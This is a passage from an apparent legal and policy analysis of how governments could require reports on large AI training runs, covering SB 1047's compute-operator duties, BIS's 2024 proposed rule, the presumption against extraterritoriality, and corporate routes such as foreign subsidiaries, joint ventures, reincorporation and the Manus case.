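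The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. (The bill also covered some fine-tuned versions of such models.) The operator needed written procedures to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
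- check the information and repeat the assessment each time a customer came back for that much computing power;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the machines, with dates and times;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down the customer's training or models promptly.

These duties addressed two gaps in the EU scheme, the customer's identity and the purpose of the work. They relied on the customer to state the purpose, but an operator that kept the access logs could later have compared them with the customer's answer.

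The section did not require operators to register a cluster or to notify anyone when a large job began. The Attorney General had to ask for the records, and so would have needed some reason to suspect that a relevant job had been run. The section also applied only when a customer was using the cluster, so it did not cover a developer training on its own. The bill dealt with such developers separately. Before training a covered model, they had to write a safety protocol and send the Attorney General a copy, which would have alerted the state to the run.

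Neither the definition of a cluster nor the operator's duties mentioned location. Californian courts normally presume that a state law applies only within California, so the duty would probably have covered clusters there and few others. An operator would have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation, which is small compared with the price of such a job. Later violations could have cost $100,000 each, up to a total of $10 million for related violations.

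### Bills since 2025

No known law or bill from 2025 or 2026 requires facilities to report AI training as such, although proposals outside the United States and the EU are harder to trace. American legislators have introduced many reporting bills for data centers, but these mostly cover electricity and water. Two examples in Congress are Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* and Senator Dick Durbin's *S. 4213* (2026). In Michigan, *2026 House Bill 6265* would require annual reports on the same two subjects.

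The US House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* defines an "AI-focused data center" as one designed or modified to support the training, fine-tuning or operation of AI. The bill is about how companies choose their sites, however. A legislature that wanted a training register could borrow the definition, but it would have to add questions about chips, customers and computing jobs.

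### Why a register of clusters does not reveal a run

Suppose a host country registers a cluster that can perform exactly 10^20 operations per second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another, so assume that the cluster averages 40% of its top speed. It then performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and the time needed to reach 10^26 is

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

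The government learns from the register that this site could complete a run above the American threshold in about 29 days, or twelve such runs in a year, but not whether any took place. The entry would be the same if the owner trained twelve models, used the cluster to answer chatbot users or left it switched off. It would also be the same if four customers each rented a quarter of the machines for 29 days, and none of them would then exceed 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

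Annual energy figures would show if a site had been idle. They would not reliably show whether an active site had trained a model, because a cluster can use about as much electricity serving a popular model as training a new one.

Reports on individual jobs narrow the possibilities much further. Even at full speed, the cluster would take nearly twelve days to complete a reportable run, so the government can rule out any shorter job as a complete run. A customer that has the whole cluster for 29 days could perform up to 2.5 × 10^26 operations, so a reportable run is possible but not certain. If the customer trained for half that time and served users for the other half, it would have used only about 5 × 10^25 operations on training. The government would have to question the developer or examine detailed logs to find out whether a reportable run took place.

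A capacity threshold also misses slower clusters that could still complete a large run. In this example, a cluster one-tenth as fast would not have to register, yet it could finish the same run in about 289 days. Few developers would want to wait that long while their competitors moved ahead. A government could lower the threshold to catch those that did, but it would have to handle registrations from many more facilities that never train a large model.

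### The host's right to inspect

The main strength of a duty tied to the location of the compute is that the host country can check the reports itself without another state's consent, even if an American company owns the data center and a Japanese company trains a model there.

The host's own law has to give officials a right of entry, and in many countries they would need a warrant. They could confirm within a day or two that the operator had the number of chips it reported. Finding out what the chips were used for months earlier is harder, because the machines look the same after a run as before it. Inspectors would depend on access logs, job records and invoices. At $2 an hour for each chip, the 29-day run would cost about $140 million on H100s, so there should be a record of the payment. A reporting law therefore needs to require operators to keep records for a set period, such as the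 seven years in SB 1047.

Inspectors who arrived during a run could also put pressure on a developer with no office in the host country. The country might be unable to collect a fine from the developer, but it could order the data center operator to cut off the developer's access to the machines until the developer answered questions. A developer partway through an expensive run would have a strong reason to cooperate.

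A host government has to be willing to use these powers. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that the domestic rules of countries such as India and Singapore will matter a great deal if developers train highly capable AI in data centers there. But governments compete for those data centers. Schmidt and Joyner describe how the Spanish region of Aragón attracted Amazon with simplified permits, and Amazon says it is investing €33 billion in AI and cloud infrastructure in Spain. A government that has just won an investment that large may hesitate to send in inspectors or interrupt a customer's run.

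## Which design still reaches a training run moved abroad?

A US reporting duty tied to the developer's nationality still applies when an American company moves a training run abroad, as long as the company conducts the run itself. A US duty tied to the location of the compute no longer applies. If the host country has its own location-based duty, the developer must report to the host government whatever its nationality, and the US government sees the report only if the host shares it.

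It isn't always obvious which company conducts a run, because developers can work through subsidiaries and on rented machines.

### Five versions of one run

Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold in the 2024 proposed rule. The table compares three duties:

- the 2024 rule, as if BIS had finalized it unchanged;
- a US territory-based duty on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations on computers in the United States;
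- the same territory-based duty in the host country.

Both territory-based duties are hypothetical.

| Who trains, and where | 2024 proposed rule | US territory-based duty | Host-country duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A US company, in its own data center abroad, held through a branch | Report | No report | Report |
| 2. A US company's foreign subsidiary, in its own data center abroad | No report from the subsidiary; unclear for the parent | No report | Report |
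| 3. A US company, on machines rented from a foreign cloud operator abroad | Report on the run; unclear for the cluster | No report | Report |
| 4. A foreign company, in the United States | No report from the company; unclear for its staff there | Report | Same as the US duty |
| 5. A foreign company, abroad | No report from the company; unclear for any American staff | No report | Report |

The branch is the easiest case, because the rule's definition of a covered U.S. person expressly includes foreign branches. If the company's cluster exceeded 10^20 operations per second, BIS would probably receive two reports, one when the company built or bought the cluster and another when it planned the run.

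A French company that trains in Norway would not have to report the run under either American duty. The US government would have to learn of it from Norway, France or its own intelligence.

If the French company had trained in Virginia instead, the 2024 rule might have revealed the run indirectly. An American cloud operator that acquired a large enough cluster would have had to notify BIS. The rule did not limit BIS's questions to the listed topics, so BIS could then have asked who was using the machines, but it would have had to raise the question itself.

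The results for the US territory-based duty depend on whether the computers or the staff must be in the United States. Engineers in San Francisco can start and supervise a run on machines in Malaysia. If the law covered anyone who "conducts a training run in the United States", their employer might have to report that run. The table is based on the assumption that the law refers to the location of the computers, so the company would not have to report. The broader wording would cover more runs, but it would tie the duty to where the developer's staff work, which is harder to establish than the location of a data center.

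### When a subsidiary trains and its parent gives the orders

Suppose a Delaware company sets up a Malaysian subsidiary that owns the data center, employs the technicians and pays for the electricity. Engineers on the parent's payroll in California choose the data, write the training code, start the run and restart it when chips fail. The subsidiary is not a covered U.S. person, but the parent is, so the parent would have to report if it "engages in" the activity of "conducting" the run. BIS's notice in the Federal Register doesn't define either term.

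The rule's structure suggests that the parent conducts this run. BIS listed conducting a run separately from acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, and either activity triggers a report. If only the owner of the machines counted as conducting a run, the rule would miss developers that rent their computers, and so many of the runs it was written for.

The parent could answer that BIS must have meant to exclude foreign subsidiaries, since it mentioned only foreign branches. That argument is good if the parent only supplies the money, but weaker if the parent's own engineers direct the run, because the parent would then be reporting its own work.

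The parent could lend its engineers to the subsidiary under a contract, so that they formally work for the Malaysian company. The engineers would still be covered U.S. persons because they are individuals located in the United States. Read literally, the rule might then require each of them to send BIS a quarterly notice. BIS probably did not intend this, since it expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and did not account for individual employees when it estimated those companies' workload.

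Approving a subsidiary's run would not clearly oblige the parent to report either. The duty covered anyone who "plans, within six months, to engage in" an activity, and the parent's board would be planning for the subsidiary, a separate company, to engage in it.

The cluster duty might apply even where the training duty does not. If the parent's engineers chose the chips and designed the network, the parent arguably took part in "developing" the cluster, even though the subsidiary owns it. BIS would then learn that the data center existed and could ask what the subsidiary was training there.

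Copying the finished model's weights to the United States would not have triggered a report, even if the parent company then sold access to the model from California. BIS planned to ask who owned and possessed model weights, but only after a company had notified it of a training run or computing cluster.

### Is renting a cluster "possession"?

A US company that rents machines from a foreign cloud operator for a training run clearly has to report the run under the 2024 rule, because the company conducts it. Whether it also has to report the cluster depends on the meaning of "coming into possession", which BIS did not define.

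How close a renter comes to possessing a cluster depends on the contract. A developer that leases a whole data center for five years, staffs it and controls who enters comes close to possessing the cluster in the ordinary sense. A developer that rents chips by the hour through a website does not, because the operator controls the building and can cut off access. Between the two, a customer may have exclusive use of the machines for years while the operator's staff maintain them. The rule also covered "acquiring" a cluster, but a customer could argue that it had acquired only the use of the machines.

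The answer makes little difference for the run of 3 × 10^26 operations, because BIS would receive a report anyway. It would matter if the developer used the same machines to train six separate models with 5 × 10^25 operations each. Each run would be at half the training threshold, so only a report on the cluster could alert BIS. The foreign operator would not have to send one, because it is not a covered U.S. person.

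### The presumption against extraterritoriality

BIS could require only the reports that the Defense Production Act authorizes, and American courts presume that an act of Congress applies only within the United States. Three Supreme Court decisions since 2010 have shaped the current test for applying that presumption.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), investors who had bought shares in Australia sued under an American securities fraud law. They argued that the case was domestic because the alleged deception had taken place in the United States. The court disagreed, holding that the law applied to purchases and sales of securities in the United States rather than abroad.

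The second case concerned RICO, an American law against organized crime. According to Arnold & Porter's *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. The European Community* (2016), the court found that only some of RICO's provisions overcome the presumption. Two of its criminal provisions can apply abroad, but a private plaintiff must show an injury to business or property in the United States. Federal courts have used the decision's two-step test ever since, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026).

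*RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon*, an essay in the *Virginia Law Review Online*, criticizes the decision because it bars private claims for foreign injuries even when an American company acting in the United States caused them. It argues that the presumption, which was meant to help judges carry out Congress's intent, now lets them override it. Under the decision, BIS could not defend a reporting demand just by pointing out that the company is American.

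The most recent of the three decisions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023). Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from foreign companies that used its trademarks around the world. The Court set the judgment aside because American trademark law did not cover all of that foreign conduct.

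The court first asks whether Congress has "affirmatively and unmistakably instructed" that the provision should apply to foreign conduct. If not, the court identifies the provision's "focus", meaning what Congress was concerned with, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

In *Abitron*, the trademark statute's focus was arguably consumer confusion. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct* notes that products made and labeled abroad could still confuse customers in the United States. A five-justice majority held that such confusion was not enough and that the defendant must have used the trademark in domestic commerce. The other four justices agreed only with the result. The decision makes it hard to argue that an American statute covers a foreign training run simply because the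 finished model could endanger Americans.

### Does the presumption block a report filed at home?

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, on which BIS based the rule, almost certainly fails the first step. The section, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows demands on "any person" but does not mention conduct abroad. General language helps little under *Abitron*, where the court found no clear instruction to apply the trademark law abroad even though that law defines commerce as "all commerce which may lawfully be regulated by Congress".

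BIS cannot solve this by mentioning foreign branches in its own rules, because Congress has to say that the Act applies abroad. The Act's definition of national defense mentions military assistance to foreign nations, but that probably would not help either. Law professor Bookman (2016) notes that since *RJR Nabisco* the Supreme Court has applied the presumption against extraterritoriality to each provision separately. Even a cross-reference to a provision that does apply abroad may not be enough.

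The second step is more favorable to BIS, at least for a company based in the United States. Section 705 authorizes the President to obtain information and punishes anyone who willfully fails to provide what he requires. The majority in *Abitron* looked to the conduct on which Congress had based liability, which here is failing to file. A company headquartered in California that does not file has failed to act in the United States, even if its computers are in Malaysia. Section 706 also helps BIS, because it allows prosecution in any district where a "failure to act" occurred, which implies that a failure to act has a location.

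A company that did not want to report could argue that the rule is really about the training run, that it owes the report only because of what it did in Malaysia, and that emailing the report to Washington is incidental. In *Abitron*, the Supreme Court repeated its warning that the presumption against applying US law abroad would be meaningless if any domestic conduct could defeat it.

The company could also object that if it were enough that no report had arrived in Washington, BIS could demand one from every developer in the world, including a French company training in France. BIS would have to answer that a failure to file takes place where the company should have acted, normally its headquarters. On that view, the duty covers a Californian company but not the French one.

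BIS has the better argument where the company is run from the United States. The reporting duty would not forbid or delay anything in Malaysia, so it is less likely to cause the international friction that the presumption is meant to avoid. Some risk remains, since Malaysia might forbid the company to disclose details of the site. Even if a court treated the training run as the relevant conduct, much of that conduct might be domestic, since engineers in California could be designing and directing the run.

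The argument is much weaker for companies that are American only on paper. The 2024 rule also covered a Japanese company's Delaware subsidiary, even if all the subsidiary's staff and machines were in Japan. Such a subsidiary would train its model and prepare its report in Japan, and its only link to the United States would be its registration in Delaware. The same problem arises for an American citizen who trains a model alone in London.

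Congress could remove most of the doubt by stating that American companies must report training runs wherever they conduct them. The presumption against extraterritoriality is a rule for reading statutes and does not limit what Congress may enact. It also would not prevent the United States from requiring reports on foreign companies' runs in Virginia, because both the training and the machines would be on American territory.

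It is also uncertain how long the powers in section 705 last, because the section is set to expire on December 11, 2026 but gives the President those powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." After a lapse, BIS could rely on those words to keep demanding information. A company could reply that the two-year extension expired with the section that contains it. Under section 706, the government could still prosecute violations committed before the expiry.

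### Filing a report and checking it

The United States can compel an American company to file a report because it has power over the company's domestic officers, offices and money. Section 705 lets a federal court order a company to obey a subpoena if the company is found, resides or does business in the court's district. If the company refuses, the court can punish it for contempt. Under section 706, the President can also ask a court for an order enforcing the reporting rule. Penalties for contempt can be much larger than the $10,000 maximum fine for failing to report.

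The same powers would let BIS do some checking from within the United States, by questioning the engineers under oath and demanding the training records. If the company usually keeps those records in Malaysia, section 705 allows it to leave the originals there and provide a copy it certifies under oath.

BIS could then compare the reported size of the run with the model's design. Under the common rule of thumb, a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens needs

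6 × (2 × 10^12) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 operations.

If the weights were in California, BIS could confirm the number of parameters directly, but it would need the company's records or testimony to confirm the amount of data.

The company's accounts offer another check. The run would cost just over $400 million on H100 chips rented at $2 an hour each and working at 40% of their top speed. An American developer that paid a foreign cloud operator that much could hardly hide it from its auditors. If the developer owned the data center, it would have paid for chips, construction and electricity instead of rent.

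These checks are better at finding errors in a reported run than at uncovering a run that the company left out. Suppose the company uses half of its Malaysian data center for the reported run and the other half to train a second model that it doesn't report. Its records of the first run could be complete and accurate. Spending on the site would look high for one run of that size, but the company could say that the remaining machines were serving chatbot users. Investigators would need to examine the job records for the whole site and confirm that no one had removed any.

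Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China, among others, have laws that compel their companies to provide data wherever they store it. Such laws may help a government obtain the records from Malaysia, but they don't provide an independent count of the machines or show that the records are complete.

That requires a visit to the site. Section 705 mentions inspections of "premises or property", but a court would be unlikely to apply those words to premises in Malaysia without a clear instruction from Congress. The argument that the company can file at home would not help, because an inspection takes place at the data center. Even if Congress expressly authorized foreign inspections, American officials would need Malaysia's consent under international law. An invitation from the company would not normally replace that consent.

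Checking is harder still when the developer rents the machines. The foreign operator's logs would be the best independent evidence of how many chips the developer used and for how long, but the operator has no reporting duty under the American rule. BIS could demand any logs the developer already had and press the developer to request the rest from the operator. The operator could refuse, and Malaysian law might require it to.

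The Malaysian government could demand the operator's logs and inspect the building, but it would learn little about the model unless the developer also had to answer questions.

### What each government knows after the move

Moving a training run abroad does not change who has to report under a US duty based on nationality. An American company has to report wherever it trains, and a French company never has to. Under a US duty based on territory, either company would have to report a run in the United States but not one abroad. If the French company moved its run from Virginia to Norway, it would no longer have to report under the territory-based duty. The 2024 rule would not have required it to report in either place.

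Under the 2024 rule, an American company would have had to report a planned run abroad to BIS. BIS could have checked the company's answers against records and testimony in the United States, but it could not have inspected the machines. If a foreign subsidiary trained the model, BIS might have received no report, depending on how much of the work the American parent did.

A US reporting duty based on the location of the compute would not require a report on any training run moved abroad. Developers would have plenty of computing capacity to use there. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2025 industry estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's capacity, which leaves almost half in other countries. Not all of that foreign capacity is suitable for AI training, but a developer needs only one data center that is large enough.

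A reporting duty imposed by the host country would cover the American branch, the subsidiary, the customer of a foreign cloud and the French company, and the host could inspect the site. If the host imposed no such duty, a report to BIS might be the only official account of the run, and no government would have checked it at the site.

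## How could a developer escape a nationality-based duty?

An American developer could have avoided most of its obligations under the 2024 proposed rule by having a foreign subsidiary conduct its training runs. It could also have reincorporated abroad or trained through a joint venture. Its founders could have left and started a new company in another country. Whether any of these would work depends on how the law defines an American company.

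### Five tests of a company's nationality

The 2024 rule used the place of incorporation, which anyone can look up in a public register. But a company can choose where to incorporate without doing any work there.

A headquarters test depends on where the company's leaders run it. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court similarly held that a company's principal place of business is normally where its senior officers direct and coordinate its activities. A headquarters move is harder to fake because it means moving people. But the headquarters' location may be open to dispute if the executives are spread over several countries.

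The other three tests depend on who owns or controls the company. An ultimate-parent test is based on where the company at the top of the ownership chain is headquartered or incorporated. The US chip rule of November 2026 uses the parent's headquarters. An ownership test is met if an American person or company holds a set share, usually half. A control test depends on who can make the important decisions, whatever the shareholding.

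The table applies each test to four developers that the 2024 rule would have missed.

| Test | Singapore subsidiary, wholly owned by a Delaware company | Cayman Islands company run from San Francisco | Malaysian joint venture, 50% American | Malaysian joint venture, 40% American, with the American partner in charge of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | No | No | No | No |
| Headquarters | No, if run from Singapore | Yes | No, if run from Malaysia | No, if run from Malaysia |
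| Ultimate parent's headquarters | Yes | Yes | Unclear, as it has two equal parents | Usually no |
| 50% ownership | Yes | No, unless one American holds half | Depends on whether exactly half is enough | No |
| Control | Yes | No, unless an American controls it | Usually yes | Yes |

A rule that combined the headquarters and control tests would cover nearly all of these cases. None of the five tests would cover a company that former employees of an American developer founded and ran in Paris with French money.

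### Training through a foreign subsidiary

BIS's rule included foreign branches in its definition of a covered U.S. person but did not mention subsidiaries. The US sanctions on Iran, published in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), define a U.S. person in almost the same words. According to TURBOFAC's *OFAC IRAN IFSR 31 CFR 561.202* (2012), a commentary on sanctions law, the basic Iran prohibitions originally applied to foreign branches but not to all American-owned subsidiaries. A developer's lawyers would therefore have had a precedent for reading BIS's definition the same way.

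The gap would also have weakened the follow-up notices. Suppose a Delaware company reported one run and then gave all its later training to a Singapore subsidiary, with no help from the parent or its American staff. For the next seven quarters, the parent would have to tell BIS that it had no reportable activity. These statements would all be true, and the parent could stop filing them after the seventh.

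Existing American rules extend to subsidiaries in three ways. One is section 560.215 of the Iran sanctions, which implements a law that Congress passed in 2012. It prohibits a foreign company that an American person owns or controls from knowingly doing business with Iran that would be illegal for the American owner. A company counts as owned or controlled if the American holds at least half of the equity, holds a majority of the board seats, or otherwise controls the company's actions, policies or personnel decisions.

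The prohibition binds the subsidiary, but the American owner is liable for the civil penalty. The government can therefore enforce the prohibition in the United States, without collecting a fine in Singapore.

Congress has seldom extended nationality-based duties to American-owned foreign companies. TURBOFAC's *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556* describes the Iran sanctions program as the only one under the main US emergency-powers act that applies most of its prohibitions to such companies. Restricting whom foreign companies may trade with also provokes other governments. An EU blocking law, for example, forbids companies incorporated in the EU, including American-owned ones, to comply with some US sanctions on Iran.

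The outbound investment rule, which restricts American investment in certain Chinese technology companies, is a closer model for a reporting duty. US Treasury's *Notification of actions of a controlled foreign entity* (2024) requires an American person to notify the Treasury of a transaction by its "controlled foreign entity" if an American would have had to report the same transaction. The entity itself does not have to report it. The term mainly covers foreign companies in which the American holds more than half of the votes or of the board's voting power.

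The outbound rule is stricter about prohibited transactions. US Treasury's *Actions of a controlled foreign entity* (2024) requires the American parent to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent its foreign entity from making one. A pure reporting duty would not need this requirement, because the foreign entity would remain free to train models.

The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, has long required American companies to report on their foreign businesses. Under a 1976 law, its Bureau of Economic Analysis conducts mandatory surveys of US investment abroad. The surveys cover foreign businesses in which an American investor holds at least 10% of the voting rights, and they collect information including finances, employment and research spending. BIS could not search the answers for AI developers, because the law restricts their use to statistical and analytical purposes. But the department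 can clearly make a parent report on a foreign company even when the parent holds far less than half of the voting rights.

BIS could have closed the subsidiary gap with one sentence based on the outbound rule. That sentence would require a covered U.S. person to report any activity by a foreign entity it owned or controlled that would be reportable if a covered U.S. person did it. A second sentence should require adding up the group's work on each model. Otherwise, a parent and its subsidiary could split the training of one model and each stay below the threshold.

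Placing the duty on the parent would also help BIS in court, because it would strengthen the argument that the relevant conduct is the parent's failure to file in the United States rather than the training in Singapore. The parent of a wholly owned subsidiary would struggle to claim it didn't know the figures, since it can normally order the subsidiary to hand them over unless local law forbids it.

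### What banks did with their swaps

American banks have already used foreign affiliates to escape US rules on swaps, mostly through paperwork. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for one that moves with the market. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks to report their swaps, and required many swaps to go through clearing houses and trade on regulated platforms.

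In 2013, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, issued guidance that many of its rules would apply to a bank's foreign affiliate if the American parent guaranteed the affiliate's swaps. The guarantee mattered because it could bring the affiliate's losses back to the United States.

Banks responded by removing the guarantees. A London affiliate could then trade with other foreign parties without following many of the American rules, although the same parent still owned it.

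The CFTC first responded by replacing the guarantee test with one that was harder to avoid. Its 2016 rule on margin, the collateral that traders post against losses, covered a "foreign consolidated subsidiary" whether or not the parent guaranteed its trades. The term means a foreign subsidiary whose results an American parent includes in its group accounts. Later that year, the commission proposed using the same test for other swap rules.

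In 2020 it dropped that proposal and adopted a narrower category, the "significant risk subsidiary", which excludes subsidiaries of American bank holding companies that the Federal Reserve supervises. The largest American banks therefore kept much of the freedom they had gained under the other rules by removing guarantees, although the margin rule's wider test stayed in place.

The banks had more to gain than an AI developer would, because the swap rules affected the cost and terms of their trades, while a reporting duty adds only paperwork. But a developer could use a similar method just as cheaply, by putting the subsidiary's name on the cloud and employment contracts without moving any machines. Group accounts would be a useful test for AI too, since auditors already check which subsidiaries a company includes in them.

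### Joint ventures and the 50% line

A test based on half ownership gives companies a reason to keep their stakes just below half. Suppose an American developer and a Malaysian fund each hold 50% of a joint venture. The Iran test covers the venture because it applies at "50 percent or greater", but the main ownership test in the outbound rule does not, because it requires the American partner to hold more than half. If the developer sold one share to the fund, the venture would fall outside the equity part of both tests.

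The developer might still be in charge with a 40% stake, for example if two passive investors held 30% each and the contract let the developer choose which models to train and appoint the head of research. The Iran rule would probably still apply because it also covers anyone who "otherwise controls" a company's actions.

The US rules on reviewing foreign investment define control in more detail. Under eCFR's *Control*, it is the power to determine, direct or decide important matters, whether or not anyone uses that power. It can come from a majority or a "dominant minority" of the votes, or from board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement to act together. If BIS used this definition, the 40% partner would have to report the joint venture's runs.

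A control test is less predictable than a test based on percentage of ownership. The developer would have to judge whether its contractual rights amounted to control, and it could be wrong in good faith. An honest mistake would not be a crime under the Defense Production Act. A sensible rule would treat half ownership as sufficient on its own and apply the control test only to smaller stakes.

Two American companies could also hold 30% each, with a foreign partner holding the remaining 40%. The American companies would together own most of the venture, but neither would own half. The equity test in section 560.215 refers to a single American person's holding, so neither company would count as the owner under it. Another rule in the Iran regulations, on frozen property, adds together the holdings of several sanctioned owners. A reporting rule could do the same for American owners and let them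 choose one to file.

An American partner with a small stake in a joint venture may have no legal right to the training records. The rule could require the partner to report what it knows or can reasonably obtain, and to secure a right to the rest of the records in any new joint-venture contract.

BIS has faced a similar ownership problem in its export controls. It lists foreign companies that can receive certain American goods only under license. These restrictions traditionally did not apply automatically to a listed company's separate subsidiaries, so an unlisted subsidiary might still be able to buy the goods. In September 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed companies.

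BIS suspended the rule that November. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is still suspended, and it will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again. Even then, it would not require anyone to report a training run.

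DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the rule's suspension to the US-China trade truce. An ownership test can thus be suspended for reasons unrelated to how well it works. China would have less reason to object to a reporting duty on American parent companies, since the duty would not restrict Chinese companies' purchases.

### Moving the place of incorporation

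A developer incorporated in Delaware could also move the top of its corporate group abroad. It would set up a company in, say, the Cayman Islands, and its shareholders would exchange their shares in the Delaware company for shares in the new one. The developer's offices and staff could stay in San Francisco.

This alone would not have ended the duty under the 2024 rule. The old Delaware company would still exist as a subsidiary and would have to report any run it conducted. So the group would also have to move the training to the Cayman company or a foreign subsidiary. Its engineers in San Francisco would still be covered as individuals.

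A headquarters test would close most of this gap. If the reporting duty covered companies either incorporated or based in the United States, as the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act does, a developer would have to move its senior managers as well as its registration to escape it.

Another solution comes from American tax law, which has had to deal with companies moving their legal home to reduce tax. Under section 7874 of the tax code, the United States can keep taxing a new foreign parent as an American company if the old company's shareholders end up with at least 80% of it, unless the group has substantial business in the new home country. A reporting law could likewise keep covering a successor with mostly the same owners, even after its managers left the country. This test would work best alongside a headquarters test, because new investors could dilute the old owners' share until the ownership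 test no longer applied.

### Founders who leave, and the case of Manus

The hardest case for a nationality-based duty is a foreign developer founded by people who have left the United States. If American engineers move to Paris and start a French company, the 2024 rule covers them as US citizens but not the company. The rule would not cover a founder who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident after they left.

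A reporting law could partly prevent escape by adapting the outbound investment rule, which bars American persons from knowingly directing a foreign company's transaction if it would be prohibited for an American (regulatory text reproduced in WilmerHale, 2024). The law could similarly require a US citizen who directs a foreign developer's training run to notify BIS. This requirement would fail if the founders were not American, and it could force an employee to choose between American law and a duty of secrecy to her employer.

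China went much further with Manus, a company that makes AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces Manus to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in 2022. The founders' group set up a Singapore company around 2023. In mid-2025, after an American venture capital firm led a $75 million investment, Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and on December 29 it announced that it was joining Meta.

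Manus was Singaporean under a test based on incorporation or headquarters. Its core algorithm development and model training had also increasingly moved to Singapore, according to Xu Shan, a director at a Chinese state research institute quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*.

Beijing nevertheless treated the sale as a foreign investment under Chinese law. On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) reported that the decision referred to the Manus "project". Chambers suggests that this wording let the regulator consider the technology and team that had come from China, not just the shares of one Singapore company. China's definition of foreign investment includes indirect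 investment within the country, so it may have covered the sale, but the decision gave no reasons. The parties could not appeal it.

Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) sums up the approach as "origin over domicile". Another law firm, O’Melveny, similarly concluded that a company that moves its seat abroad remains exposed if its core technology, founders or research infrastructure come from China.

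The order worked. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reported that Manus became independent again under its founders on September 1, after earlier shareholders including Tencent and Sequoia China bought Meta's stake for $2 billion. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) had reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

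Singapore, the new home country, did not resist China's move. Caixin Global's *Singapore Says China Didn't Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026) quoted a minister as saying that the intervention had broken no local law and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States.

Beijing probably succeeded as much because of the parties' remaining ties to China as because of its legal theory. Morgan Lewis argues that China's power to enforce such an order depends on what the parties still have there, such as the founders' families, the company's staff and data, or the buyer's suppliers and revenue. Two Manus executives had reportedly been advised not to leave China, although the Commerce Ministry said it was unaware of this. A founder with no relatives in China and a buyer with no business there could have ignored the order more easily.

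China has since tightened its control over people and money. Rules in force since July 1 give officials broad powers over capital and personnel that cross the border, according to CNA's *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments* (2026). Rules that took effect on September 15 also let officials stop citizens from leaving whose departure would affect the security of the country's industry or technology, according to an August 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9.

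The United States could not easily copy this for a reporting duty, because it has no comparable general power to keep engineers at home. An origin test is also too vague for a duty that companies must follow without being asked. Chambers concedes it is hard to say in advance how much connection to China is enough. A regulator that blocks one sale can decide that question afterwards, but a developer has to know before its run begins whether it must file a report. It would be fairer to let officials send a written demand to a named company with strong American ties, though the government would first have to learn that the company was training a large model.

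### Would a reporting duty drive developers away?

Critics can object that nationality-based duties give companies a reason to change nationality. In the worst case, the government would lose the report, the tax revenue and its other powers over the company.

The case of Manus offers some support for this objection. Morgan Lewis attributes moves like the one Manus made to American rules that restrict investment in Chinese AI companies. Investors worried about those rules press companies with Chinese origins to close their Chinese entities, move their teams and stop serving the Chinese market. A rule based on nationality has therefore already led AI companies to change their nationality.

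These companies moved to gain access to American capital, however. An American developer that left might lose some of that access, or at least have to reassure its investors. It would avoid a few hundred hours of paperwork a year, a small burden compared with the roughly $400 million in rented computing power that a single run of 3 × 10^26 operations costs. Companies that moved abroad for tax reasons could hope to save far more. No AI developer is known to have left the United States because of the mandatory survey that BIS sent out in January 2024, although one survey is a much weaker test than a permanent duty.

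Staff can also tie a developer to a country. A developer can change its registration in a few weeks, but it may not be able to persuade hundreds of researchers to leave California. If they stay, the company will probably still fall under a headquarters or control test.

Chip export rules also give developers a reason to keep their headquarters in the United States. The November 2026 rule added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these requirements don't apply to qualifying buyers that are headquartered in the United States or have a parent headquartered there. A developer could lose that advantage by moving its headquarters to Singapore, but could keep it if it only reincorporated in the Cayman Islands. This incentive therefore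 supports a duty based on headquarters much more than one based on incorporation.

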